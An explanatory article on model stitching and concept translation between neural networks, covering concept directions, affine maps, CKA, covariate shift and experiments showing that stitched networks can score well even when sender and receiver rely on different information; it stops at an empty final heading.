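# Testing concept translations between neural networks on shifted, rare and adversarial inputs

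## What does it mean to translate a concept from one neural network to another?

A neural network is a series of numerical steps, called layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "zebra". The layers represent the photograph as lists of numbers, and training determines what those numbers stand for. Two networks trained separately seldom use their numbers in the same way. One may have a number that rises with stripes while the other has no matching number, even if both label photographs equally well. To translate a concept between them, researchers fit a function that converts one network's internal numbers into the other's, then read the concept from the converted numbers.

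Researchers always fit such a function on a limited set of inputs and usually test it on more of the same kind. Such tests don't show whether the concept keeps its meaning on other inputs. This matters especially when somebody states a goal in one network's concepts ("keep the patient free of pain") and a system built on another network has to act on it, because the system will meet situations that nobody considered when fitting the function.

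### Activations and concept directions

When a network that labels photographs processes a photograph $x$, each of its middle layers outputs a vector of numbers, often several hundred entries long. This vector is the network's activation at that layer, written $h(x)$. The activation space is the space in which all such vectors for a given layer lie.

The network may carry information about stripes in its activations even if it has an output for "zebra" and none for "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave a now standard method for finding it. For stripes, the method runs photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs through the network up to the chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the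 concept direction is the vector $w$ perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side. The inner product $w \cdot h(x)$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how strongly stripes are present in $x$. *ConEx* (2026) finds a concept direction more simply, by taking the mean activation of examples with the concept and subtracting the mean activation of examples showing other concepts.

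A concept direction is estimated from limited data, so it may be unreliable even before it is translated. Both methods return a vector for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its measured influence on the label stays consistent. If the classifier separates the two sets badly, *FastCAV* (2025) takes this as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. A direction can also pick up something related to the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes along a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept directions can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

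### Stitching

The usual way to build and test a translation is stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The sender, $S$, supplies the activations, and the receiver, $R$, takes them as input to its later layers. For an input $x$, their activations at the chosen layers are $h_S(x)$ and $h_R(x)$. The receiver's remaining layers are $g_R$, so the receiver on its own computes $g_R(h_R(x))$.

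1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their own parameters can change any more.
2. Cut both at the chosen layers and insert a translation map between the sender's front and the receiver's back. The map is usually affine: it multiplies the sender's activation by a matrix $M$ and adds a vector $b$.
3. Fit $M$ and $b$, and nothing else, on the fitting data.
4. Run the stitched network $g_R(M h_S(x) + b)$ on inputs left out of the fit, and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

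Step 4 is informative only if the map is weak, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself, and the stitched network would then do well whatever the sender's activations contained. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked whether their map could do this by using an untrained network with random parameters as the sender. The stitched network did badly, especially when they cut at a late layer. In image networks the map is weaker than a general affine map, because it applies the same small affine function at every position in the image. It can recombine the features at a position but cannot move information from one position to another.

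What the map learns depends on what the fit asks for, and three objectives are in use. Task-loss matching asks for correct labels:

$$\min_{M,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_R(M h_S(x)+b),\; y\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label of $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the fitting data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for wrong answers, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. Soft-label matching replaces the true label by the receiver's own output, a full set of probabilities such as 70% zebra and 20% tiger:

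$$\min_{M,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_R(M h_S(x)+b),\; g_R(h_R(x))\big)\big]$$

Direct matching ignores outputs and compares activations at the point of the cut:

$$\min_{M,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\lVert M h_S(x)+b-h_R(x)\rVert\,\big]$$

Suppose the receiver mistakes a striped sofa for a zebra. Task-loss matching penalises the stitched network for repeating the mistake, while soft-label matching penalises it for not repeating it. Direct matching ignores the label and fits the translated activation to the receiver's own activation, including along directions that the receiver's later layers never use. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call both label objectives potentially too "forgiving", since the map can exploit irregularities in how the networks decide, and direct matching potentially too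 "penalizing". Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used the name "task loss matching" for both label objectives because their results with the two correlated very highly, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two can behave differently. Below, task-loss matching means matching to true labels unless stated otherwise.

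Direct matching also takes the least compute. With squared distances it becomes ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution. If the rows of $A$ are the sender's activations and the rows of $B$ are the receiver's, the best linear map is $A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, computed their maps from just 100 images, which is enough because every position in every image supplies its own equation. Label-based fits commonly start from this solution. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that any further training on labels then has to increase the distance to the receiver's activations, since the starting point already has the smallest possible distance.

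The two objectives give different results in practice. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of ResNet-20 networks (a common image classifier) that differed only in their random starting parameters. Fitting to the receiver's outputs gave nearly the receiver's full accuracy. Direct matching gave fairly good accuracy at some layers but very poor accuracy at others.

### Translated concept scores and concept disagreement

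Accuracy says nothing about any particular concept. For that, take a concept direction $w$ in the receiver's activation space and apply it to a translated activation. The translated concept score of an input is

$$w \cdot (M h_S(x) + b)$$

and the receiver's own score for the same input is $w \cdot h_R(x)$. The concept disagreement is the gap between them:

$$D(x) = \big|\, w \cdot (M h_S(x)+b) - w \cdot h_R(x) \,\big|$$

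Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries, and that the receiver's own activation for some photograph is $(3, 1)$ while the translated one is $(2, 1)$. If "striped" is the direction $(1, 0)$, the scores are 3 and 2, so $D$ is 1. If "furry" is the direction $(0, 1)$, both scores are 1, so $D$ is 0. The map has translated "furry" exactly but understated "striped". The receiver's later layers might still output "zebra" from both activations, in which case an accuracy test would miss the error.

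For a concept direction of length 1, the disagreement $D(x)$ is at most the distance between the translated activation and the receiver's own, which direct matching makes small. A good direct match on an input therefore guarantees a small disagreement on that input for every such direction. Task-loss matching doesn't guarantee this, even on the fitting data, because translated activations can produce the right label while being far from the receiver's own.

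The size of $D$ depends on the length of $w$ and on how widely scores normally vary, so a raw value of 1 may be trivial for one concept and large for another. $D$ also measures only agreement with the receiver, which can itself be wrong. If the receiver's direction and the translated score both miss the stripes on a badly lit zebra, $D$ is close to zero even though both scores are wrong.

### Centered kernel alignment

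Many studies compare networks without fitting a map, most often with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and, for each network separately, tabulate how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two tables. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' activations, with the mean of every column set to zero, the common linear version is

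$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either activation space, or scaling it uniformly, leaves the score unchanged. CKA is good at some jobs: given two ResNet-18 image classifiers from different random starts, it matched layers to their counterparts in 96% of cases in the tests by Balogh and Jelasity, though in only 35% for a small vision transformer, a different type of network. But it yields no map, so it cannot carry a concept anywhere, and its value need not follow performance. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. The score fell below 0.7, against an average of about 0.92 for ordinary stitched pairs of the same type, and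 accuracy hardly moved.

### What researchers first concluded from successful stitching

Stitching layers go back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Lenc and Vedaldi called two networks' representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other, at least approximately, for every image. The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three further layers. The three senders had structures similar but not identical to AlexNet's. One was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, another on images of places, and the third on a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi used the true labels of ImageNet training images to fit each map, then measured how often the combined network's first guess was wrong on ImageNet validation images. AlexNet alone is wrong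 on 43% of them.

| Networks joined after | Sender from ImageNet | Sender from places | Sender from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Feeding the sender's activations into AlexNet without a fitted map gave an error rate above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the early layers of different networks are interchangeable and hence equivalent, and that deeper layers are less so because they are more specific to the task. Going from "interchangeable" to "equivalent" is a large step, because they defined equivalence by activations on every image but tested only labels on one collection. An experiment in the same paper suggests that the difference between activations and labels matters. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps within a single network to undo the effect of turning an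 image upside down, and from the third convolutional layer onwards, the maps that reproduced the activations more closely gave worse classifications.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to argue that successful networks all arrive at roughly the same representations. They called this the "Anna Karenina" picture, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, and contrasted it with a "snowflakes" picture in which every successful network works in its own way inside. They measured the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks from different random starts could replace one another's early layers at any depth with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched into a network trained with labels with a penalty of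 at most about 5 points. In one pairing of this kind on CIFAR-10, the CKA score ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers while the penalty never passed 3 points, which they considered a weakness of CKA. Stitching in the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images even lowered the error of one trained on 10,000.

From this they argued that good networks learn similar representations and that more data or more training gives better versions of the same ones. The compatibility they measured is real, and the random-sender control makes it hard to attribute it to the map alone. Researchers now dispute what it implies about the information inside the networks. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks that represent very different information, and Balogh and Jelasity traced misleading successes to task-loss matching.

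### Four kinds of test input

A translation can be applied to four kinds of input, and doing well on one kind is only weak evidence that it will do well on the others. Suppose the translation was fitted on daylight photographs of animals.

Held-out inputs of the same kind are more daylight photographs from the same collection. Testing on them shows whether a map has merely memorised its fitting data, and the average of $D$ over them is a fair estimate for the whole collection. The accuracy figures of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues all come from such tests. This includes the results for the sender trained on places, because Lenc and Vedaldi both fitted and scored its map on ImageNet.

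A changed domain contains a different kind of picture, such as pencil drawings or night-time infrared images. Nearly every input differs from the fitting data, so any failures should show in the average. They are harder to interpret, though, because the direction $w$ also came from daylight photographs and may no longer track stripes. If it doesn't, a small $D$ is not evidence that the translation tracks stripes.

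Rare cases, such as a zebra foal with spots instead of stripes, belong to the original domain but are so uncommon that the fitting data contain few or none of them. Even a large disagreement on a rare case barely changes the average. If one photograph in 10,000 has a disagreement of 10 and the rest have none, the mean is 0.001. A tester has to look for rare cases deliberately and score them separately.

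To find adversarial inputs, the tester alters or generates images, or searches a large collection of real ones, to make $D(x)$ as large as possible. One clear failure proves that the map fails somewhere, but a search that finds none shows only that none turned up with that method and amount of effort. How often such an input would occur by chance matters less if a system uses translated scores to choose between outcomes, because picking the highest score is itself a search and can select an input whose translated score is too high.

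## Why can a map that fits its data be wrong on other inputs?

A linear map can match the receiver on every input it was fitted to but be wrong on a new one. This happens when two features always occur together in the fitting data, because a map that uses either feature, or any mixture of the two, gives the same output there. The smallest example has one number on the receiver's side and two on the sender's.

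### Shape and colour

Suppose each input is a picture of a circle or a square, coloured red or blue. The receiver's activation is a single number, the shape $s$, which is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The sender's activation has two entries, $(s, c)$, where the colour $c$ is +1 for red and −1 for blue. In the fitting data all circles are red and all squares are blue, so $s = c$ in every picture.

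A linear map gives shape $s$ a weight $a$ and colour $c$ a weight $b$, and outputs $as + bc$. (An affine map also adds a constant, which must be zero here to fit both the red circles and the blue squares.) When $s = c$, the output is $(a+b)s$, so every map with $a + b = 1$ reproduces the receiver exactly. For a red square, $s = -1$ and $c = +1$, so the receiver outputs $-1$ and the map outputs $b - a$. Since $a + b = 1$, these differ by $2|b|$.

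| Weights $(a, b)$ | Error on the fitting data | Map's reading for a red square | Disagreement with the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | +3 | 4 |

Testing on held-out pictures from the same collection doesn't help, since all four maps have zero error there too.

The fitting procedure determines which of these maps a researcher gets. The pseudoinverse solution for direct matching is the minimum-norm map, the one with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, write it as $X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the fitting inputs and $y$ holds the values to match. For a single red circle, $X = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, which gives $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.5)$. This map outputs 0 for a red square, halfway between the values for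 circle and square.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can end at different weights. Every fitting input is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so each step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, but starting from $(0.8, -0.2)$ it ends at $(1, 0)$, and from $(-0.2, 0.8)$ at $(0, 1)$. The starting weights, which are usually random, therefore determine how the map translates a red square.

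If the sender encodes only colour, the only linear map that fits is $c$ itself. It gives +1 for a red square, but the receiver gives −1. Trained networks can similarly come to rely on colour or on shape.

### How much a shift can raise the error

The same reasoning works for activations of any size. Suppose that the receiver's activation is an exact linear function of the sender's, $h_R(x) = M^{*} h_S(x)$, on every input. (To allow for an added constant, give the sender's activation one more entry that always equals 1.) The fitted map is $M$, and the error matrix is $E = M - M^{*}$. On one input the error is the vector $E\,h_S(x)$, and its average squared length is

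$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert E\,h_S(x)\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\big(E\,\Sigma\,E^{\top}\big),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(x)\,h_S(x)^{\top}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the sender's activations. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ is the average squared size of the activations along $u$, or the second moment of that direction. When the inputs change, $\Sigma$ becomes a new matrix $\Sigma'$ while $E$ stays as it was, and the error becomes $\mathrm{tr}(E\,\Sigma' E^{\top})$.

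Suppose $E$ has a single row, a unit vector along a direction in which the fitting data has second moment 0.0001. The expected squared error is then 0.0001. If a shift in the inputs raises that second moment to 1, the error rises to 1, even though the map hasn't changed.

The shape and colour example produces exactly these numbers if the fitting data contain a few mismatched pictures. The direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which a matched picture has size 0 and a mismatched one has squared size 2. If one picture in 20,000 is mismatched, the second moment along this direction is 0.0001. In a collection where colour is independent of shape, it is 1. The map $(0.5, 0.5)$ has an error row of squared length 0.5, so its expected error rises from 0.00005 to 0.5. A held-out test would probably miss this, because 1,000 random pictures from the original collection have a 95% chance of including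 no mismatched picture.

An error of length 1 is ordinary in a direction this thin. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) studies fits to values that contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Along a direction with second moment $s_i$, the least-squares estimate from $n$ inputs has variance $\sigma^2/(n s_i)$ around the truth. With 10,000 inputs, noise of variance 1 and a second moment of 0.0001, that variance is 1. Each direction contributes $\sigma^2/n$ to the error on the fitting distribution, and $(\sigma^2/n)(t_i/s_i)$ after a shift that changes its second moment from $s_i$ to $t_i$. Least-squares errors are therefore largest in the directions where the fitting data are thinnest, and the average error over those data gives these directions almost no weight.

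Researchers often steady such a fit with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. This removes most of the scatter but also most of the signal, because it keeps only a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of the true weight along each direction, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $s_i = 0.0001$, that fraction is 9%, which in the example moves the map most of the way back to $(0.5, 0.5)$ even when the fitting data contain red squares. Lei and colleagues instead set the shrinkage using the second moments of the new domain, which they estimate from unlabelled examples, and this beat ridge regression in their simulations. Their method requires already having examples from the new domain.

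A shift can also reduce the error if it makes the inputs smaller along the directions in which the map is wrong. Mallinar and colleagues fitted minimum-norm linear classifiers to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their second moments and raised accuracy, while adding noise increased the smallest second moments and lowered accuracy. Both changes lowered the accuracy of ResNets, though blur did so less than noise.

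For shifts in general there is a bound:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(E\,\Sigma' E^{\top}\big)\;\le\;\kappa\;\mathrm{tr}\big(E\,\Sigma\,E^{\top}\big),\qquad \kappa=\lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma'\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\big)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that every direction has second moment 1 in the fitting data, so $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of new to old second moment in any direction. $\kappa$ also bounds the growth of the average squared concept disagreement for any concept direction. In the example with one mismatched picture in 20,000, a shift to unrelated shape and colour gives $\kappa = 10{,}000$.

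The bound is infinite when some direction has second moment zero in the fitting data and a positive one after the shift. In the opening example, $s = c$ in every fitting picture, so a single red square after the shift makes the bound infinite. A map that fits perfectly can then have an error of any size, though the error may be small. The map $(0.5, 0.5)$ is off by only 1 on a red square. A direction that is absent both before and after the shift adds no error. When there are fewer fitting activations than entries in each sender activation, some directions always have second moment zero in the fitting data.

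A careful choice of fitting inputs keeps $\kappa$ small. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls this ratio the relative condition number and assumes in its main results that it is finite. It proves that if the possible activations form a closed and bounded set in $d$ dimensions, some weighted selection of at most $d^2$ of them keeps $\kappa$ at or below $d$ under any later shift. For instance, when all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, the worst shift is to red squares alone (or blue circles alone, or both), and it multiplies the error by exactly 2. Finding this selection requires knowing which activations are possible, which is hard for a large network.

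### Three causes of failure

The formula above covers changes in the inputs that don't alter the relation between the two networks' activations. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs for a given input unchanged. Not every shift in a translation problem is of this kind, even though both networks are frozen, because the relevant input is the sender's activation rather than the picture.

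**The data do not determine the map.** A correct linear map exists, but others fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem across machine learning. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and these predictors can behave very differently in deployment. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, and distinguishes this failure from those caused by a structural mismatch between the training and deployment domains. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions elsewhere. In the shape and colour example, every point on the line $a + b = 1$ fits the data. Adding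 one red square gives the equation $b - a = -1$, which leaves $(1, 0)$ as the only solution, though noisy data would require more than one red square.

**The sender lacks the information.** A sender that encodes only colour has the same activation for a red square as for a red circle, so no function of that activation, linear or not, gives the right shape for both. Researchers can search for pairs of inputs that a network confuses in this way. Adding mismatched pictures to the fitting data exposes the problem but doesn't fix it. If they make up 10% of the data, the best weight on colour falls from 1 to 0.8 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.36. Covariate shift no longer describes this case, because the distribution of receiver activations for a given sender activation has changed, although neither network has. In the original data a red object is always a circle, and after the shift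 it may be a circle only half the time.

**The true relation is not affine.** Suppose the sender encodes colour $c$ and a second number $m$, which is +1 if shape and colour match and −1 if they don't. These two numbers determine shape, $s = cm$, but no affine function of $c$ and $m$ equals their product. In the original data $m$ is always +1, so the map $c$ fits perfectly. If every picture is mismatched, the perfect map is $-c$, and if half of them are, no affine map does better than the constant 0. Lei and colleagues make the general point that when the true relation is not linear, the best linear fit depends on the mix of inputs, even if the relation stays the same. They correct for this by weighting each fitting input by its frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old. The correction becomes very noisy where that ratio is large, and it can't account for mismatched pictures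 if the fitting data contains none.

At least in the example, we can tell the three causes apart by adding data and then trying a more flexible map. The last two columns assume that all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common in the new fitting data.

| Sender's activation | Minimum-norm reading for a red square, original fit | Mean squared error of the best affine map, new data | Mean squared error of the best map of any kind, new data |
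|---|---|---|---|
| $(s, c)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(c, m)$ | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The test is harder to interpret in real networks. A flexible map may compute the concept itself, and the sender may encode some of the information linearly, some in another form, and some not at all.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how far real networks of a common type satisfy the assumption of a linear relation. A model of this type turns an input into a vector $f(x)$, has a vector $g(y)$ for each label $y$, and makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Ordinary image classifiers and language models have this form at their last layer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and the first model's vectors span the whole space, then an invertible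 linear map turns one model's $f$ into the other's. An affine translation at that layer would then be correct on every input.

Nielsen and colleagues then prove that two models can assign nearly the same probabilities, as measured by a small Kullback–Leibler divergence (the standard measure), without their representations being linearly related. For example, one two-dimensional model might arrange its classes as clusters around a circle, and a second might have the same clusters in an order that separates neighbouring classes. An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or mirror the circle but cannot reorder the clusters. Making the label vectors $g$ longer drives both models' probabilities for the leading label towards 1, and the divergence between the models towards 0, without moving the clusters. The models then differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability among the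 wrong labels, which barely affects the divergence. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to perfect training loss with no linear relation between their representations. On CIFAR-10, some trained models with similarly good performance did have substantially different representations, apparently through a similar mechanism.

If the fitting data contain only two classes, a linear map between two such models can usually map one model's two cluster centres onto the matching centres in the other. The reordering would then go unnoticed until a third class appeared.

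### Function and representation in linear networks

The examples so far assume that two networks can do the same job with different activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how different the activations can be in two-layer networks with no nonlinear step. The first layer turns an input $x$ into a hidden activation $W_1 x$, and the second turns that into the output $W_2 W_1 x$. The paper describes every pair $(W_1, W_2)$ that reaches the lowest possible training error, regardless of how training found it.

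Some of this freedom is harmless for translation. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, does not change the outputs, and the linear map $Q$ translates between the old and new activations on all inputs. The rest can cause problems. Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions that are relevant to the task, directions that occur in the training data but are irrelevant to the task, and directions that never occur in the data. The hidden layer may represent irrelevant directions if the second layer cancels them, and without further constraints the network's response to the missing directions is arbitrary. In one demonstration, a network that solved its task perfectly had hidden activations that formed the outline of an elephant. They conclude that networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions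 with similar representations.

A good linear fit between two networks' activations can be poor evidence that the networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, in pairs that computed the same function and pairs that didn't. The fit was slightly better on average when the function was the same, but it depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had found. When the first network's activations included irrelevant directions, they predicted the second's well even if the functions differed, because they contained more information to predict from.

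Braun and colleagues then asked what could push networks towards representations that reflect the task. They found that robustness to noise in the parameters does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. If small random errors disturb the weights, the expected training loss is, up to constants, $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same table of similarities between training inputs (the kind that CKA compares), and their hidden activations on those inputs differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressure, for example from training methods that favour small weights, could explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. They call it a bias of training and not a general principle.

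A map fitted between two networks that are robust to parameter noise would be a perfect rotation on the training inputs, but not necessarily on others. The formula for these solutions contains an arbitrary term for input directions that never occur in training, because weight noise along those directions does not increase the training loss. On an input with a component in such a direction, the rotation can be wrong by any amount. The term disappears only in the solutions with the smallest total weights, where both networks ignore the missing directions and the rotation holds on every input.

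Experiments with a nonlinear network showed the same pattern. Braun and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They could reshape one network's hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also rewrote networks without changing the functions they compute, for example by adding hidden units that have no effect on the output. Parameter noise then raised the test error faster than it did in the original networks. Changing the weights only along input directions absent from the training images did not alter the networks' sensitivity to parameter noise.

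## Can two networks be joined successfully when they rely on different information?

Two networks can be joined without any loss of accuracy even if one relies on colour and the other on shape. In some experiments, the joined network still scores well when random numbers replace the sending network's activations. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a map fitted to labels has translated a particular concept correctly.

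### Late layers in place of early ones

*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first sign of the problem. Bansal and colleagues had joined networks only at matching depths. For all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets, Hernandez and colleagues joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, using maps fitted to CIFAR-10 labels. A late sender layer worked almost anywhere earlier in the receiver, with accuracy near 90%, close to that of the original networks. They had expected a sender layer to work at only one or two nearby depths.

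This is odd if networks discard detail from layer to layer. A receiver cut at an early layer normally gets fine detail about edges and textures, which a late sender layer should have lost. Hernandez and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Late layers may keep more detail than people assume, or the map may send the receiver something quite different from its usual activations that still produces the right label. They tested the second explanation, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis, by measuring how far the mapped activations were from the receiver's own. Label-fitted maps usually produced activations further away than directly matched maps did, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they left the question open.

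### Colour networks and digit networks

Smith and colleagues built a case where they knew what each network relied on. They placed white handwritten digits from MNIST on backgrounds of ten colours, varying each colour slightly from image to image, and made four datasets:

- Correlated: every digit has its own colour (all 0s on red, all 1s on green, and so on), so colour and shape both give the label.
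- Digit: the colours are random and the label is the digit.
- Colour: the colours are random and the label is the colour.
- Colour-Only: there is no digit, and the label is the colour.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and joined pairs of networks at one of five matching points. The map was the usual affine function applied at every position, with a rescaling step (batch normalisation) before and after it. They fitted it to labels on Correlated images and tested it on held-out Correlated images. They counted two networks as compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

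Every sender passed at every cut when the Digit network was the receiver. These are the average accuracies for the earliest cut, over five random starts:

| Network | Alone, on Correlated images | As sender into Digit | As receiver from Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

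Bansal and colleagues interpreted a gain in accuracy as a sign that the sender's representation was better than the receiver's. That interpretation leads to a contradiction here, because it implies both that Colour-Only is better than Digit (99.9% against 97.8%) and that Digit is better than Colour-Only (98.5% against 68.6%).

The digit network also improves when stitched to itself, so the map itself must be learning something. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, control for this by putting the same trainable map into each network on its own and using the result as the baseline. The colour senders would still beat this baseline, by 99.9% to 99.5%. Weakening the map does not help either. When Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the map, a colour sender still reached at least 99.9% in a digit network at every cut. A penalty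 100 times stronger broke most of these joins, but it also broke most joins of the colour network to itself.

The concept "has a closed loop" is true of 0, 6, 8 and 9. As with the red circles and blue squares, a map could build the translated score entirely from colour, and the score could then be wrongly high for a 3 painted on the colour that belongs to 8. High accuracy on Correlated images is equally consistent with this map and with one that passes on shape, because a network trained to name colours may still carry shape in its activations. Images with mismatched colours would distinguish the two. Athanasiadis and colleagues attribute the problem to the method's inability to detect what each network ignores, and propose a repair that uses constructed inputs.

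### Senders with nothing in common with the receiver

To rule out the possibility that the sender was passing on information about shape, Smith and colleagues removed shape from the images. They joined Colour-Only senders to receivers trained on ordinary greyscale digits, then fitted and tested the map on plain colour patches. The digit network alone is 99.0% accurate on digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every cut.

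The map here has learned to turn "red" into an activation that the receiver's later layers label "0". Reading "has a closed loop" from the translated activation still gives a number, but the number doesn't measure a loop, because the picture doesn't contain one.

They next removed the sender. For each class they drew one random vector, the size of the receiver's input at the cut, and made thousands of noisy copies of it. These clusters also stitched successfully into the Digit network, and later into a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Two further experiments used ResNet-50s trained on real data. One joined an ImageNet network, given photographs from ten classes, to a network that identifies ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound). The other used Stylized-ImageNet, in which local texture no longer predicts the class, so a network trained on it has to rely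 on shape. Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture.

| Cut before | Noise into ImageNet | Photographs into birdsong | ImageNet into Stylized | Stylized into ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.77% | 15.40% | 58.39% | 10.61% |
| Block 2 | 4.11% | 19.00% | 58.61% | 11.23% |
| Block 3 | 96.59% | 25.00% | 61.53% | 17.60% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.20% | 65.31% | 30.26% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.60% | 70.43% | 45.45% |
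| Final linear layer | 100% | 88.40% | 74.34% | 49.17% |
| Receiver alone | 76.13% | 77.98% | 60.18% | 76.13% |

The last row gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver. For that receiver, Smith and colleagues used the accuracy on ordinary photographs (60.18%), which is higher than its accuracy on stylised images (56.18%).

A birdsong network might have a direction for "rising pitch". Photographs have no pitch, but their translated activations would still have a score along that direction, even in a stitched network that gets 88.4% of its labels right.

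The failures are harder to interpret. The Stylized sender stayed far below the ImageNet network's 76.13%, but the whole Stylized network reaches only 56.18% on stylised images, so this pairing had little chance of passing. It passes at every cut when compared with the ImageNet network's accuracy on stylised images, which is 7.15%. Many early cuts also failed, and Smith and colleagues note that a failed join may only mean that training didn't find a good map. They trained these maps briefly and without tuning.

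Mai and colleagues joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of 24 layers, using a small nonlinear network as the map. When they fitted the map to labels from a random start, the stitched network was 25.1% accurate. When they first trained the map to reproduce the receiving network's final activations and then fitted it to labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable as evidence that two networks are not functionally similar. That seems too generous if a better starting point can double the accuracy, because a low score may then reflect a poor start rather than a difference between the networks.

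### Why these joins work

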